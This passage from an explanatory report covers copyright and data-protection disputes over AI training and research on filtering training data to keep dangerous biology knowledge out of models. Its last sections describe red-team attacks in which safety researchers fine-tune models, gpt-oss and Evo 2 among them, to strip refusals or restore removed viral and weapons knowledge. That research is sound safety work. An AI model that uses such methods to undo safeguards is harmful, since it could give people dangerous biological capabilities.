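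Authors received nothing for most of the seven million files, because many were duplicates and the class covered only books with a standard identifying number whose owners had registered the copyright in time. The agreement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to delete or retrain a model. It settled only past claims and did not permit Anthropic to generate copies of the books.

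### Thirteen authors against Meta

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the training of Llama on their books, which Meta had also downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer and agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but he disagreed with most of the rest of Alsup's reasoning.

Chhabria considered three ways in which Llama might harm the authors' market:

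- **Llama might reproduce their books.** The authors' own expert could not get more than 50 words of any of them out of the model, even with prompts designed for the purpose. The later tests on Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* fit this finding.
- **Meta had not paid for licences.** Chhabria rejected this argument as circular.
- **Llama might help people flood the market with competing books.** He thought this could often defeat fair use, but the authors had barely raised it and offered no evidence.

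Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write, since no pupil can produce endless competing books with almost no effort. He stressed that Meta had won because the thirteen authors suing it made the wrong arguments, and that the ruling affected only them. He expected unlicensed training to be illegal in many circumstances.

Someone like Inés could now try to provide the missing evidence. The Amazon sales study might help, but she would still have to link the fall in revenue to a particular model, and her own sales records would matter more than the average for a genre. If she succeeded, market dilution would allow training claims to cover cases that output claims do not.

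The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria thought a judge should consider the downloads together with their purpose, which was training, so the fair-use finding covered them too. He let one piracy claim proceed. The authors alleged that Meta had distributed their books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file may also send pieces of it to others.

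### Song lyrics and news articles, still undecided

Two larger disputes could settle some of these disagreements, but neither judge had ruled by mid-November 2026.

In their first suit against Anthropic, Concord, Universal and other music publishers ask Judge Eumi Lee to find that the company infringed the lyrics to 499 songs. They object both to the training and to what Claude generates (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic says that training on lyrics is fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). At a hearing on October 30, Lee called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

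So far the publishers have had more success restricting outputs than restricting training. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep the filters meant to stop its models from reciting lyrics while the case continued. Two months later Lee refused to order the company to stop training on the lyrics, because the publishers had not shown a harm that money could not repair.

Music publishers have also struggled to use the piracy evidence. They learned from Alsup's rulings that Anthropic had downloaded books with BitTorrent, and in August 2025 asked to add claims about this to their suit. Lee refused that October, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). Music publishers later accused Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of taking the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs. On November 4, 2026, a judge dismissed those claims but allowed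 the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

The larger case is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft together. The plaintiffs include the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that both sides have asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and that on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

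The news publishers say that OpenAI copied 10.8 million works. If Stein found that OpenAI infringed all of them, and each counted as a separate registered work, the minimum damages of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion.

OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure helps OpenAI on fair use because it suggests that few people have ChatGPT recite articles instead of reading the newspaper. But at that rate, a service with a billion chats a day would produce about 1,200 such copies daily, and a count of exact copies misses close paraphrases. In October 2025, Stein let the authors pursue a claim over ChatGPT's detailed summaries of novels, including *A Game of Thrones*.

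The news publishers also object to ChatGPT's retrieval of current articles, and deny that putting an article online gives OpenAI an implied licence (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. It thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). If Stein takes that view, OpenAI could keep its models and still owe the publishers money for fetching their articles and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers.

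### The US government takes a side

The Justice Department backed fair use for AI training in September 2026. OpenAI published an excerpt from the government's brief on October 30, along with 19 others from trade groups, librarians, law professors and authors. Rijo notes that several of the briefs attack the dilution theory. The Copyright Office, however, had accepted in its 2025 report that dilution can count as market harm.

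The Justice Department's position does not bind judges. Ross cited a department statement to the Third Circuit, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against Ross. The department's support may carry more weight in a case about a chatbot than in one about a legal search engine, but Stein will apply the same four factors.

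Copyright owners have also tried a claim that does not depend on fair use. American law prohibits removing information such as an author's name from a work to conceal infringement, and cleaning training data can remove it. On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal of such claims over an AI coding model. Anthropic cited the decision the next day in its defense against the music publishers, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reported.

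### German courts separate the dataset from the model

European judges ask whether a specific exception covers the copying, because they have no general fair-use doctrine to apply. The EU's text-and-data-mining exceptions cover much of this copying.

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg for downloading one of his pictures while building its dataset. LAION had used software to check that the picture matched its description. In September 2024 the regional court held that the exception for scientific research covered the download, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. Kneschke, who is in much the same position as one of our million photographers, could not stop a non-profit from compiling data that companies then used for commercial training.

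GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, did better against OpenAI in Munich. It sued after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the regional court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that this was itself copying. The judges accepted that the mining exception can cover copies made to assemble and analyse a dataset, but held that it does not cover a work that stays inside the finished model, because by then the developer has done more than extract information from it.

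The court also held OpenAI liable for the lyrics ChatGPT displayed. OpenAI had argued, as Anthropic does in California, that the user who types the request makes the copy. The judges disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model, and the users' prompts were too simple to determine the result. They ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and pay damages. OpenAI appealed.

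One ruling allowed most copying for training but penalised both the memorised copy and the output. It would be a useful precedent for the lighthouse photographer.

### Getty's case and the place of training

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over photographs in Stable Diffusion's training data. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about the training and the outputs but kept its claim about the model itself. It had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the United Kingdom, so British copyright law did not apply to the training. Stability had also blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples of infringing pictures, so a court order against those outputs would have achieved little.

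Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the UK by making the model available there. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing, such as a model, could be an imported article. But she found that Stable Diffusion's parameters did not store copies of Getty's pictures, and held that a model that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over early versions that had sometimes generated imitations of its watermarks. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the importing question.

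The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics word for word, whereas Getty's claim about the model did not rest on proof that it had memorised particular photographs. Location is a more serious problem, because a British photographer may have a valid complaint about training that no British court can hear if the training took place abroad. GEMA's output claim avoided this problem because German users received the lyrics in Germany.

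A Hungarian case has put these questions to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answers bind courts in every member state. The publisher Like Company sued Google after Google's chatbot summarised a Like Company article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to an aquarium near Lake Balaton. In 2025 the Hungarian court asked whether displaying such a summary counts as communicating the article to the public. It also asked whether training involves legally relevant copying, whether the mining exception covers it, and whether the chatbot's provider is responsible for what the chatbot produces in response to a user's prompt.

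### Japan's test of enjoyment

Japan has come closest to what Google proposes. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone use a work, as far as necessary, when the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Unlike reading a novel for pleasure, analysing a million novels for statistical patterns is not enjoyment. The exception covers commercial developers, and copyright owners have no statutory right to opt out.

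Japan's copyright exception, which covers AI training, has two limits. Copying must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, gives copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis as an example of such harm. The agency's 2024 guidance also says that the exception doesn't apply if a developer trains a model partly to reproduce the creative expression in particular works. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on one singer's albums so that it generates recognisable parts of her songs would not be covered, but one who wants only her general style might be.

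Japanese law then applies the ordinary infringement test to outputs. A generated picture infringes if it resembles an earlier work closely enough and depends on it. Under the guidance, judges can usually presume dependence if the work was in the training data, even if the user had never seen it. So the lighthouse photographer would have no claim over the training, but proof that her picture was in the dataset would help her sue over the near copy. Even a system that regulates outputs works better when copyright owners can find out what a developer trained on.

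### Which claims led to a remedy

Sorting the decided cases by what the owner objected to shows a clearer pattern than sorting them by country.

| What the owner objected to | Owner succeeded | Owner lost or gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Taking pirated copies | *Bartz* | *Kadrey*, except for the claim about sharing files |
| Copying works to train | *Ross* | *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and Kneschke's case; Getty gave up |
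| The model as a copy | *GEMA* | *Getty* |
| Copies in the outputs | *GEMA* | Getty gave up after Stability blocked the prompts |

The largest payment by far was for piracy. Piracy is easier to prove because a download is a single event that leaves records, and the owner does not have to persuade a judge that a new technology will harm the market for her work. Damages for each work also make a class action worthwhile even when each owner has lost only the price of a paperback. But the authors could prove the downloads only because their lawsuit gave them access to Anthropic's records. The music publishers learned about the downloads from that case and have not yet won anything for them.

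Punishing piracy changes what developers pay for books but doesn't remove their right to train on them. After *Bartz*, a developer could buy one copy of each of Inés's novels, scan it and train on it, perhaps for $15 a title instead of $3,000. If it bought used copies, she would receive nothing. People who think training should require an author's consent would see little improvement in this, and they would be right that the ruling gives her no power to refuse.

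*Ross* is the only ruling in the table that penalised training without any piracy or any copy in the output. It took six years, and Ross had closed its research service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. Thomson Reuters is unlikely to collect much from a defunct company, but it lost a competitor long before the court decided whether that competitor had broken the law. Large developers, by contrast, can afford to keep operating while a case continues. Owners still bring new claims, and the Copyright Alliance counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits in November 2026 (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*).

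## Personal data, voices and faces: is training on people unlawful?

Copyright initially belongs to whoever made a work, who is often not the person it describes. A girl in a birthday photograph doesn't own the copyright in it, and a man whose address appears on a web page probably didn't write the page. In Europe, both can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information relating to an identifiable person, even if it is already public online.

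A company that trains a model on personal data needs one of the GDPR's legal bases. Consent is one, but a developer that scrapes the web rarely knows whom to ask. Companies can instead rely on "legitimate interest", which lets them use personal data without consent if they have a good enough reason and the use does not harm the people concerned too much. Those people have a right to object, but the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

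Dnes argued in *Generative AI*, written for a 2024 symposium, that the GDPR mainly regulates inputs, because a company needs a legal basis for its training dataset even if the model never reveals anything about anyone. He preferred California's approach, which spares companies that take reasonable precautions against linking data to individuals, and he feared that European developers would have to abandon entire datasets that did no harm. The main court ruling on training since then was more permissive than he feared.

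### The three steps

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, where Europe's national regulators agree on common positions, how legitimate interest applies to AI. The regulators had no shared view at the time. The board issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that December.

Suppose a social network wants to train a chatbot on its users' public posts. In one post, a mother has written under a birthday photograph that her daughter's asthma didn't spoil the party.

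The network first names its interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The Board gives a chatbot that assists users as an example of an interest that may qualify. A vague wish to advance AI would probably fail, but a company about to launch a product can easily state a specific interest.

Next, the network has to show that it needs the data. If a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose just as well, the network may not use the posts. It should also consider using less personal data, for example by replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, which loses little when the model only has to learn how people write. But a developer can nearly always argue that more real text makes a better model, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise without training a model of its own.

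The last step weighs the network's interest against those of the mother, the girl and everyone else in the posts. The Board lists many considerations, including how private the information is, how many people it concerns and what might happen to them, but gives no formula for weighing them. Much depends on whether people could reasonably expect the use. The mother made her post public, which counts in the network's favour, but the Board warns that a mention in a privacy policy doesn't by itself create an expectation. A scraper that takes the same photograph from the same page should find this step harder, because it has no relationship with the mother, while the network can at least write to her.

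A company whose case for training on personal data is too weak can strengthen it by adding safeguards beyond those the law requires. The Board suggests waiting between collecting data and using it, letting people opt out without giving a reason, and accepting reports that a model has repeated someone's personal details. Regulators may also consider whether the developer limits harmful uses of the finished model, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people). Output controls can therefore help justify training under European privacy law, much as they can under American fair use.

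### Whether the model itself is personal data

The Board also had to decide whether the GDPR applies to a trained model. If it does, a business that runs somebody else's model may need its own legal basis, and the mother could ask that business to remove her daughter's details.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) had already argued that language models do not store personal data. His office's discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), became the best-known statement of that view. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quoted its central reason, that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, storing a model would then not count as using personal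 data, although people could still ask a chatbot's operator about the system's inputs and outputs. The law would still apply to the training dataset and the chatbot's answers, but not to the model's parameters.

The Board rejected any general rule on whether models are anonymous. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from its parameters, or obtaining it by querying the model, is insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators must consider all the means someone might reasonably use.

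Models memorise unevenly, so a low average risk of extraction doesn't satisfy this test. A model that can recite one much-discussed politician's home address isn't anonymous, even if nobody could extract anything from it about the girl with asthma. The Board also expects more rigorous testing of a model that anyone can obtain than of one that only a company's staff can use. Anyone who has a model's parameters can bypass its output filters, so the developer of an open-weight model needs other safeguards, such as differential privacy, which the Board mentions as evidence in a developer's favour.

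Hamburg had a point, since a model contains no record filed under the girl's name. But the Board answered that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it. Experiments that recovered whole books from models support the Board, and Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), has stated that language models can reproduce personal information word for word.

A developer that trained unlawfully does not necessarily lose its model. If the model still contains personal data, regulators judge case by case how far the unlawful training affects later use, and a business that adopts the model should check where the data came from. The Board thinks the GDPR no longer applies to running a model once the developer has made it anonymous, though a regulator could still penalise the earlier data collection. This rewards developers for preventing memorisation, but it would also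 let them scrape data unlawfully, anonymise the model afterwards and keep it. American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models that were trained unlawfully.

### Meta's users in Cologne

In April 2025 Meta announced that from May 27 it would train its models on what adult European users had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop it, but the court refused on May 23.

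The judges followed the same three steps. Meta described an assistant that would answer questions, help plan holidays and draft text in a way that suited local habits, and the judges accepted this as a legitimate interest. The consumer group argued that Meta could instead use synthetic data (generated by software) or only people's conversations with its AI. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, Meta credibly showed that it had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and that they would not work as well. The group also argued that Meta had to justify each item of data. The judges rejected this because they thought no developer could do it, and they would not interpret the law as requiring the impossible.

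The judges partly agreed with the consumer group about what users could expect. They found that users could expect AI training only for material posted from June 26, 2024, when Meta had originally planned to start. They still let Meta use earlier posts, some 14 years' worth for someone who joined Facebook in 2010, because users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private, and because the posts were already public. Meta also said that it removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers.

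This reasoning is least convincing for people who appear in somebody else's posts. The girl in the photograph has no account, so only her mother can object. Schools, nurseries and companies could not object for their accounts, so the children in a nursery's public pictures could keep Meta from using those pictures only by persuading the nursery to hide them. The judges recognised the problem but thought the danger to any one person was small, since a detail that occurs once in an enormous dataset is unlikely to appear in the model's output.

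The caption about asthma raises a harder problem. The GDPR prohibits the use of health information and some other sensitive data unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban if the company collects the items together and cannot separate them. The Cologne judges were sure that Meta's dataset contained sensitive items. In their view, a woman who writes publicly about her own health gives up this protection for herself, but she can't give it up for her daughter.

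The judges avoided this conclusion by applying a rule from cases about search engines, under which the ban applies only after the person concerned asks for removal. They reasoned that European lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in AI and could not have meant to make large-scale training impossible. A search engine can drop a link when someone complains, but a developer can't easily remove information about one girl's asthma from a trained model. The judges knew this and relied partly on Meta's promise to leave such data out of later training so that it would gradually fade. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reported that the federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, had called the decision "unbelievable".

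In *AI hot mess*, Pesch (2025) also objected to the procedure. Pesch, a law professor, spoke to two people who had attended the hearing, one of them on the consumer group's side. The night before, the Irish regulator had published a one-page statement in Meta's favour that cited no provision of the GDPR. Both sources recalled the judges saying that they would probably have to agree with it. Both also recalled Hamburg's commissioner abandoning his view that language models hold no personal data and promising urgent action against Meta. He dropped that plan after the ruling to keep the European position consistent. In the judges' written account of his evidence, which is milder, he accepts much of Meta's reasoning but doubts that Meta needs data such as number plates and credit card numbers.

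Because these were emergency proceedings, the judges decided only what was more likely than not and could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. A full trial could end differently. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, also applied for an emergency order in Schleswig-Holstein, a month after the training had begun, and the court there dismissed the application in August 2025 for lack of urgency. Opponents of a training run therefore have a realistic chance of an emergency order only in the few weeks between the company's announcement and the start of training.

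### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much earlier. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it temporarily banned OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban 12 days later, after OpenAI had supplied information and offered to cooperate. It also ordered OpenAI to make several changes, including running a publicity campaign about how ChatGPT uses data.

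In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Nairametrics (2024) quoted its finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". The formal charge was the narrower one that OpenAI had not proved it identified a legal basis before it started training. So the Garante did not establish that training a chatbot on web pages is unlawful in itself, and a company that had documented its legitimate interest in advance might have avoided this part of the fine. The fine also covered an unreported data breach, inadequate information for users, missing age checks and a failure to run the publicity campaign.

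OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled it on March 18, 2026 without ruling on the question of training. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across several EU countries normally answers to the regulator in the country of its main European office. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office in February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed by then. The judge disagreed, finding that the Garante should have sent the file to Ireland, as other national regulators had done, because it had not yet made its final decision.

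Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind. If so, no European penalty for training a generative model was still standing in March 2026, after almost three years of disputes over ChatGPT.

| Attempt to enforce the GDPR | Outcome | Did a court decide whether training was lawful? |
|---|---|---|
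| Consumer group against Meta, Cologne | Court refused an emergency order | Yes, provisionally, in Meta's favour |
| SOMI against Meta, Schleswig-Holstein | Court dismissed the application as not urgent | No |
| Garante's fine on OpenAI, Rome | Court annulled the fine | No |

### Which regulator can reach the company

OpenAI was most exposed to regulators in early 2023, when it had no recognised office in the EU. Any national regulator could act alone and threaten its access to an entire country. Once OpenAI opened an Irish subsidiary, a single lead authority took over from all of them, even for conduct before the opening. A company can therefore influence which regulator it faces.

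Pesch considers the Irish authority notoriously friendly to business, though she notes it has also fined TikTok €530 million and Facebook €1.2 billion over transfers of data abroad. It chose to negotiate with Meta, which had told it about the plan in March 2024. Meta delayed the training at the regulator's request, improved the objection form and added de-identification. The regulator then allowed the training and asked for a report by October 2025 on whether the safeguards worked. Users gained a usable way to refuse, which is more than either German lawsuit achieved, but not the opt-in noyb had demanded.

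Such pressure works better on a company that announces its plans than on one that scrapes quietly, because the publicity gives opponents weeks to seek an emergency order. Pesch thinks Meta gave its users more control than its rivals did. X users learned mainly from a viral post that Elon Musk's company xAI was training its Grok model on their posts by default.

A developer with neither an office nor customers in Europe is even harder for regulators to reach. The GDPR can apply to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, but a regulator that fines one may need a foreign court to collect the fine. In practice, enforcing European rules on training depends heavily on the developer wanting to sell its model's outputs to Europeans, and the Garante got its quickest results by threatening that business.

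### Faces and voices

De-identification protects people less in photographs than in text. Meta can delete a name and a phone number from a caption, but a neighbour would still recognise a girl's face in the photograph. The Cologne judges accepted that, because adults and institutions post photographs of children, some would enter the dataset despite Meta's efforts to exclude them.

Voices can enter training data by a similar route. Meta says in its objection form that it doesn't train on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. Pesch points out that this exception could cover a voice message that the recipient asks the AI to transcribe. Meta could then use the message even if the sender had objected to training on data from her own account, because the recipient decides whether to share it.

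The Board is stricter about models built to imitate one person. It says that a generative model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice can never count as anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce that person. If a company fine-tuned a model on our singer's albums and sold the result, it would need a legal basis for both training and running the model, and it would have trouble arguing that she expected this. Unlike a rule about datasets, the GDPR also covers a service that clones her voice from a clip that a user uploads, without training on her recordings. A hobbyist who makes a voice model at home and keeps it to himself may fall outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activities.

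Illinois gives companies less room to argue, because its biometric privacy law requires written permission even when a company has a good commercial reason. If a developer extracted voiceprints from a podcast that is free to download without the podcaster's written permission, she would have a claim in Illinois, while in Cologne the developer could still win by passing the three-step test.

She would first have to prove that the developer extracted a voiceprint rather than just processing the recording as sound. The musicians suing Suno and Google and the journalists suing Nvidia face the same difficulty. Clearview AI's collection of face data was easier to detect because the company sells searches of its database. Even so, its $50 million settlement came to less than three cents an image.

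Lim proposes a new data right that would treat claims about personality separately from claims to control data about people's behaviour. The singer's complaint about a cloned voice is the first kind. The mother's complaint is closer to the second, because nobody wants to imitate her daughter and she just doesn't want a company to use the photograph. A law against digital replicas would help the singer, but it wouldn't help the mother if the model never produced a likeness of her daughter.

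A singer or actor with enough leverage, or a union such as SAG-AFTRA, can also bargain for a contract that requires an employer to ask before it trains on a performance or generates a replica. The contract binds only the company that signed it, so performers still need a general law against others, such as a developer that takes the finished film or song from the internet.

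## Does leaving data out of training keep an ability out of the model?

Privacy regulators and copyright owners want developers to leave certain material out of training, and some developers remove material for safety, such as text about biological weapons. All of them need to know whether a model trained without the relevant data also lacks the ability. Researchers have tested this mostly with biology, and in most experiments filtering made the model much worse at the filtered subject. In some experiments, though, anyone with the missing data could restore the ability for under $100 of computing.

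### How a filter works

The filter that takes the least computing is a list of words. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a language model draw up a list of terms from about 24,500 documents on sensitive biology. Their software set aside any training document that contained two or more of these terms. Nearly 92% of documents passed the filter.

A list like this can mistake an article on a computer virus for one on disease. Developers therefore add a classifier, a small model that learns from labelled examples how to sort documents. It scores each document the list has flagged, and those above a chosen threshold are deleted. Lowering the threshold removes more sensitive text but also more harmless biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and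 deleted everything the list had flagged, about 8.4% of the main training documents.

A classifier that scores well in tests may not filter training data well. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared several classifiers on documents written by an AI model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored best. But when they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the AI-written documents differed too much from real web pages, and they used the smaller classifier alone.

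Deleting whole documents also discards useful material. An article on water-saving greenhouses may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and deleting the article to remove that sentence takes out the information about farming too. If the developer keeps the article, the model learns from the sentence, because language models can learn from very small fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

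Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens (words or parts of words) rather than whole documents. In one version, the model still reads the flagged tokens during training but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces the flagged tokens, so the model never sees them. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove the model's medical ability without removing the rest of its biology. For the same loss of medical ability, the model kept more of its ability in biology when they filtered tokens than when they deleted documents.

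### How to tell whether a filter worked

A good filter weakens the model in the chosen subject, leaves its other abilities alone and is hard to undo. Researchers usually measure ability with multiple-choice questions, which models can often answer without knowing the subject. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the model being tested judge each answer separately, so that it couldn't compare them.

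Anthropic's filter reduced a model's accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would again score 25%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the model lost a third of its lead over guessing. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, science or programming. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose. The team did not test whether anyone could restore the lost knowledge.

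### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues, at the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on sensitive biology when they had to judge each answer separately. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

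The researchers then attacked their own models with adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training intended to restore what the developer removed. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters once. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 305 million tokens of text on the filtered subject.

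Filtering also remained effective after harmless fine-tuning, such as when businesses train open-weight models on their own documents, as they often do. When the team fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text, the safeguards they had added after training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of the sensitive subject did not increase.

The filter did not help when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions from the summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when given each question with the summary that contained the answer. A user could get the same result by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search engine. The researchers reply that a person with a search engine could find and read the paper herself, so the model would add little. Their argument is reasonable for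 these questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. It is less reassuring for papers that a non-expert can't follow, because the model might be able to explain them.

Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It complements filtering because it made the models worse at using the summaries. No combination of safeguards withstood attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Kyle O'Brien, the first author, later wrote on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and that he worries companies treat it as a robust solution.

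### Larger models lose more

Rathi and Radford's results suggest that larger models do not work out the missing material from what remains, at least for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model, trained with flagged tokens blanked out, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they deleted whole documents instead, the figure was about one thirtieth.

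The models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects such as law or physics. They could still produce medical words but rarely used them correctly. For example, one generated the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Some researchers expected filtering to make a model harder to control, since it might need to understand a dangerous question to refuse it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and refused few others. The model trained with whole documents deleted refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily tell a subject it was trained on from one it wasn't. But the filtered models were bad at telling one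 medical subject from another, so a developer could not use this method to allow questions on neurology and refuse those on infectious disease.

OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. Before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it filtered harmful biology out of the training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved. The two did about equally well on biology. Other differences between them may hide an effect, but the result is unsurprising if models learn from small fragments, because about half the material in those other datasets remained.

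The same researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, imitating an attacker with millions of dollars for computing. The model almost entirely stopped refusing requests, but it still did worse than o3, a stronger OpenAI model, on nearly all the company's own biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the "High" risk threshold, where a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of that conclusion, which reflects the limited ability of a 2025 model more than the strength of the filter.

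### Keeping the knowledge for some users

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone who uses the model, including vaccine researchers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it "a blunt instrument" for this reason and describes an alternative developed with the research company AE Studio. The developer adds groups of neurons to the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, only the virology group changes. The developer can later delete that group from the public version of the model and keep it in a version for an approved laboratory.

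Each of the four subjects can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. The researchers tested seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a group weakened the model about as much as filtering would have, and the knowledge was about as hard for an attacker to restore. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products, and the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Some dangerous abilities may also be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge, which is a problem for filtering too.

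The method is most useful for hosted models. Publishing the weights with the virology group included gives that group to everybody, so a developer that publishes weights would have to choose one version, just as it would with filtering.

### Models trained on proteins and DNA

Some of the models that worry biosecurity researchers are protein and genome models, which learn to predict missing parts of biological sequences much as a chatbot learns to predict words. Scientists use them to study disease and design drugs, and their developers usually publish the weights. The developers' main safeguard is filtering the training data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

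Two research groups tested that safeguard in 2025 by fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral sequences. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that less than one hour of training on a single high-end AI chip was enough for the model to learn to predict viruses closely related to those in the new data. Learning to predict more distant relatives was much harder. Longer training improved predictions by about 20% in one of two cases and made no significant difference in the other. The group also found that the model's internal activity already contained useful information about viruses before any fine-tuning, presumably because the model had learned general patterns from other organisms.

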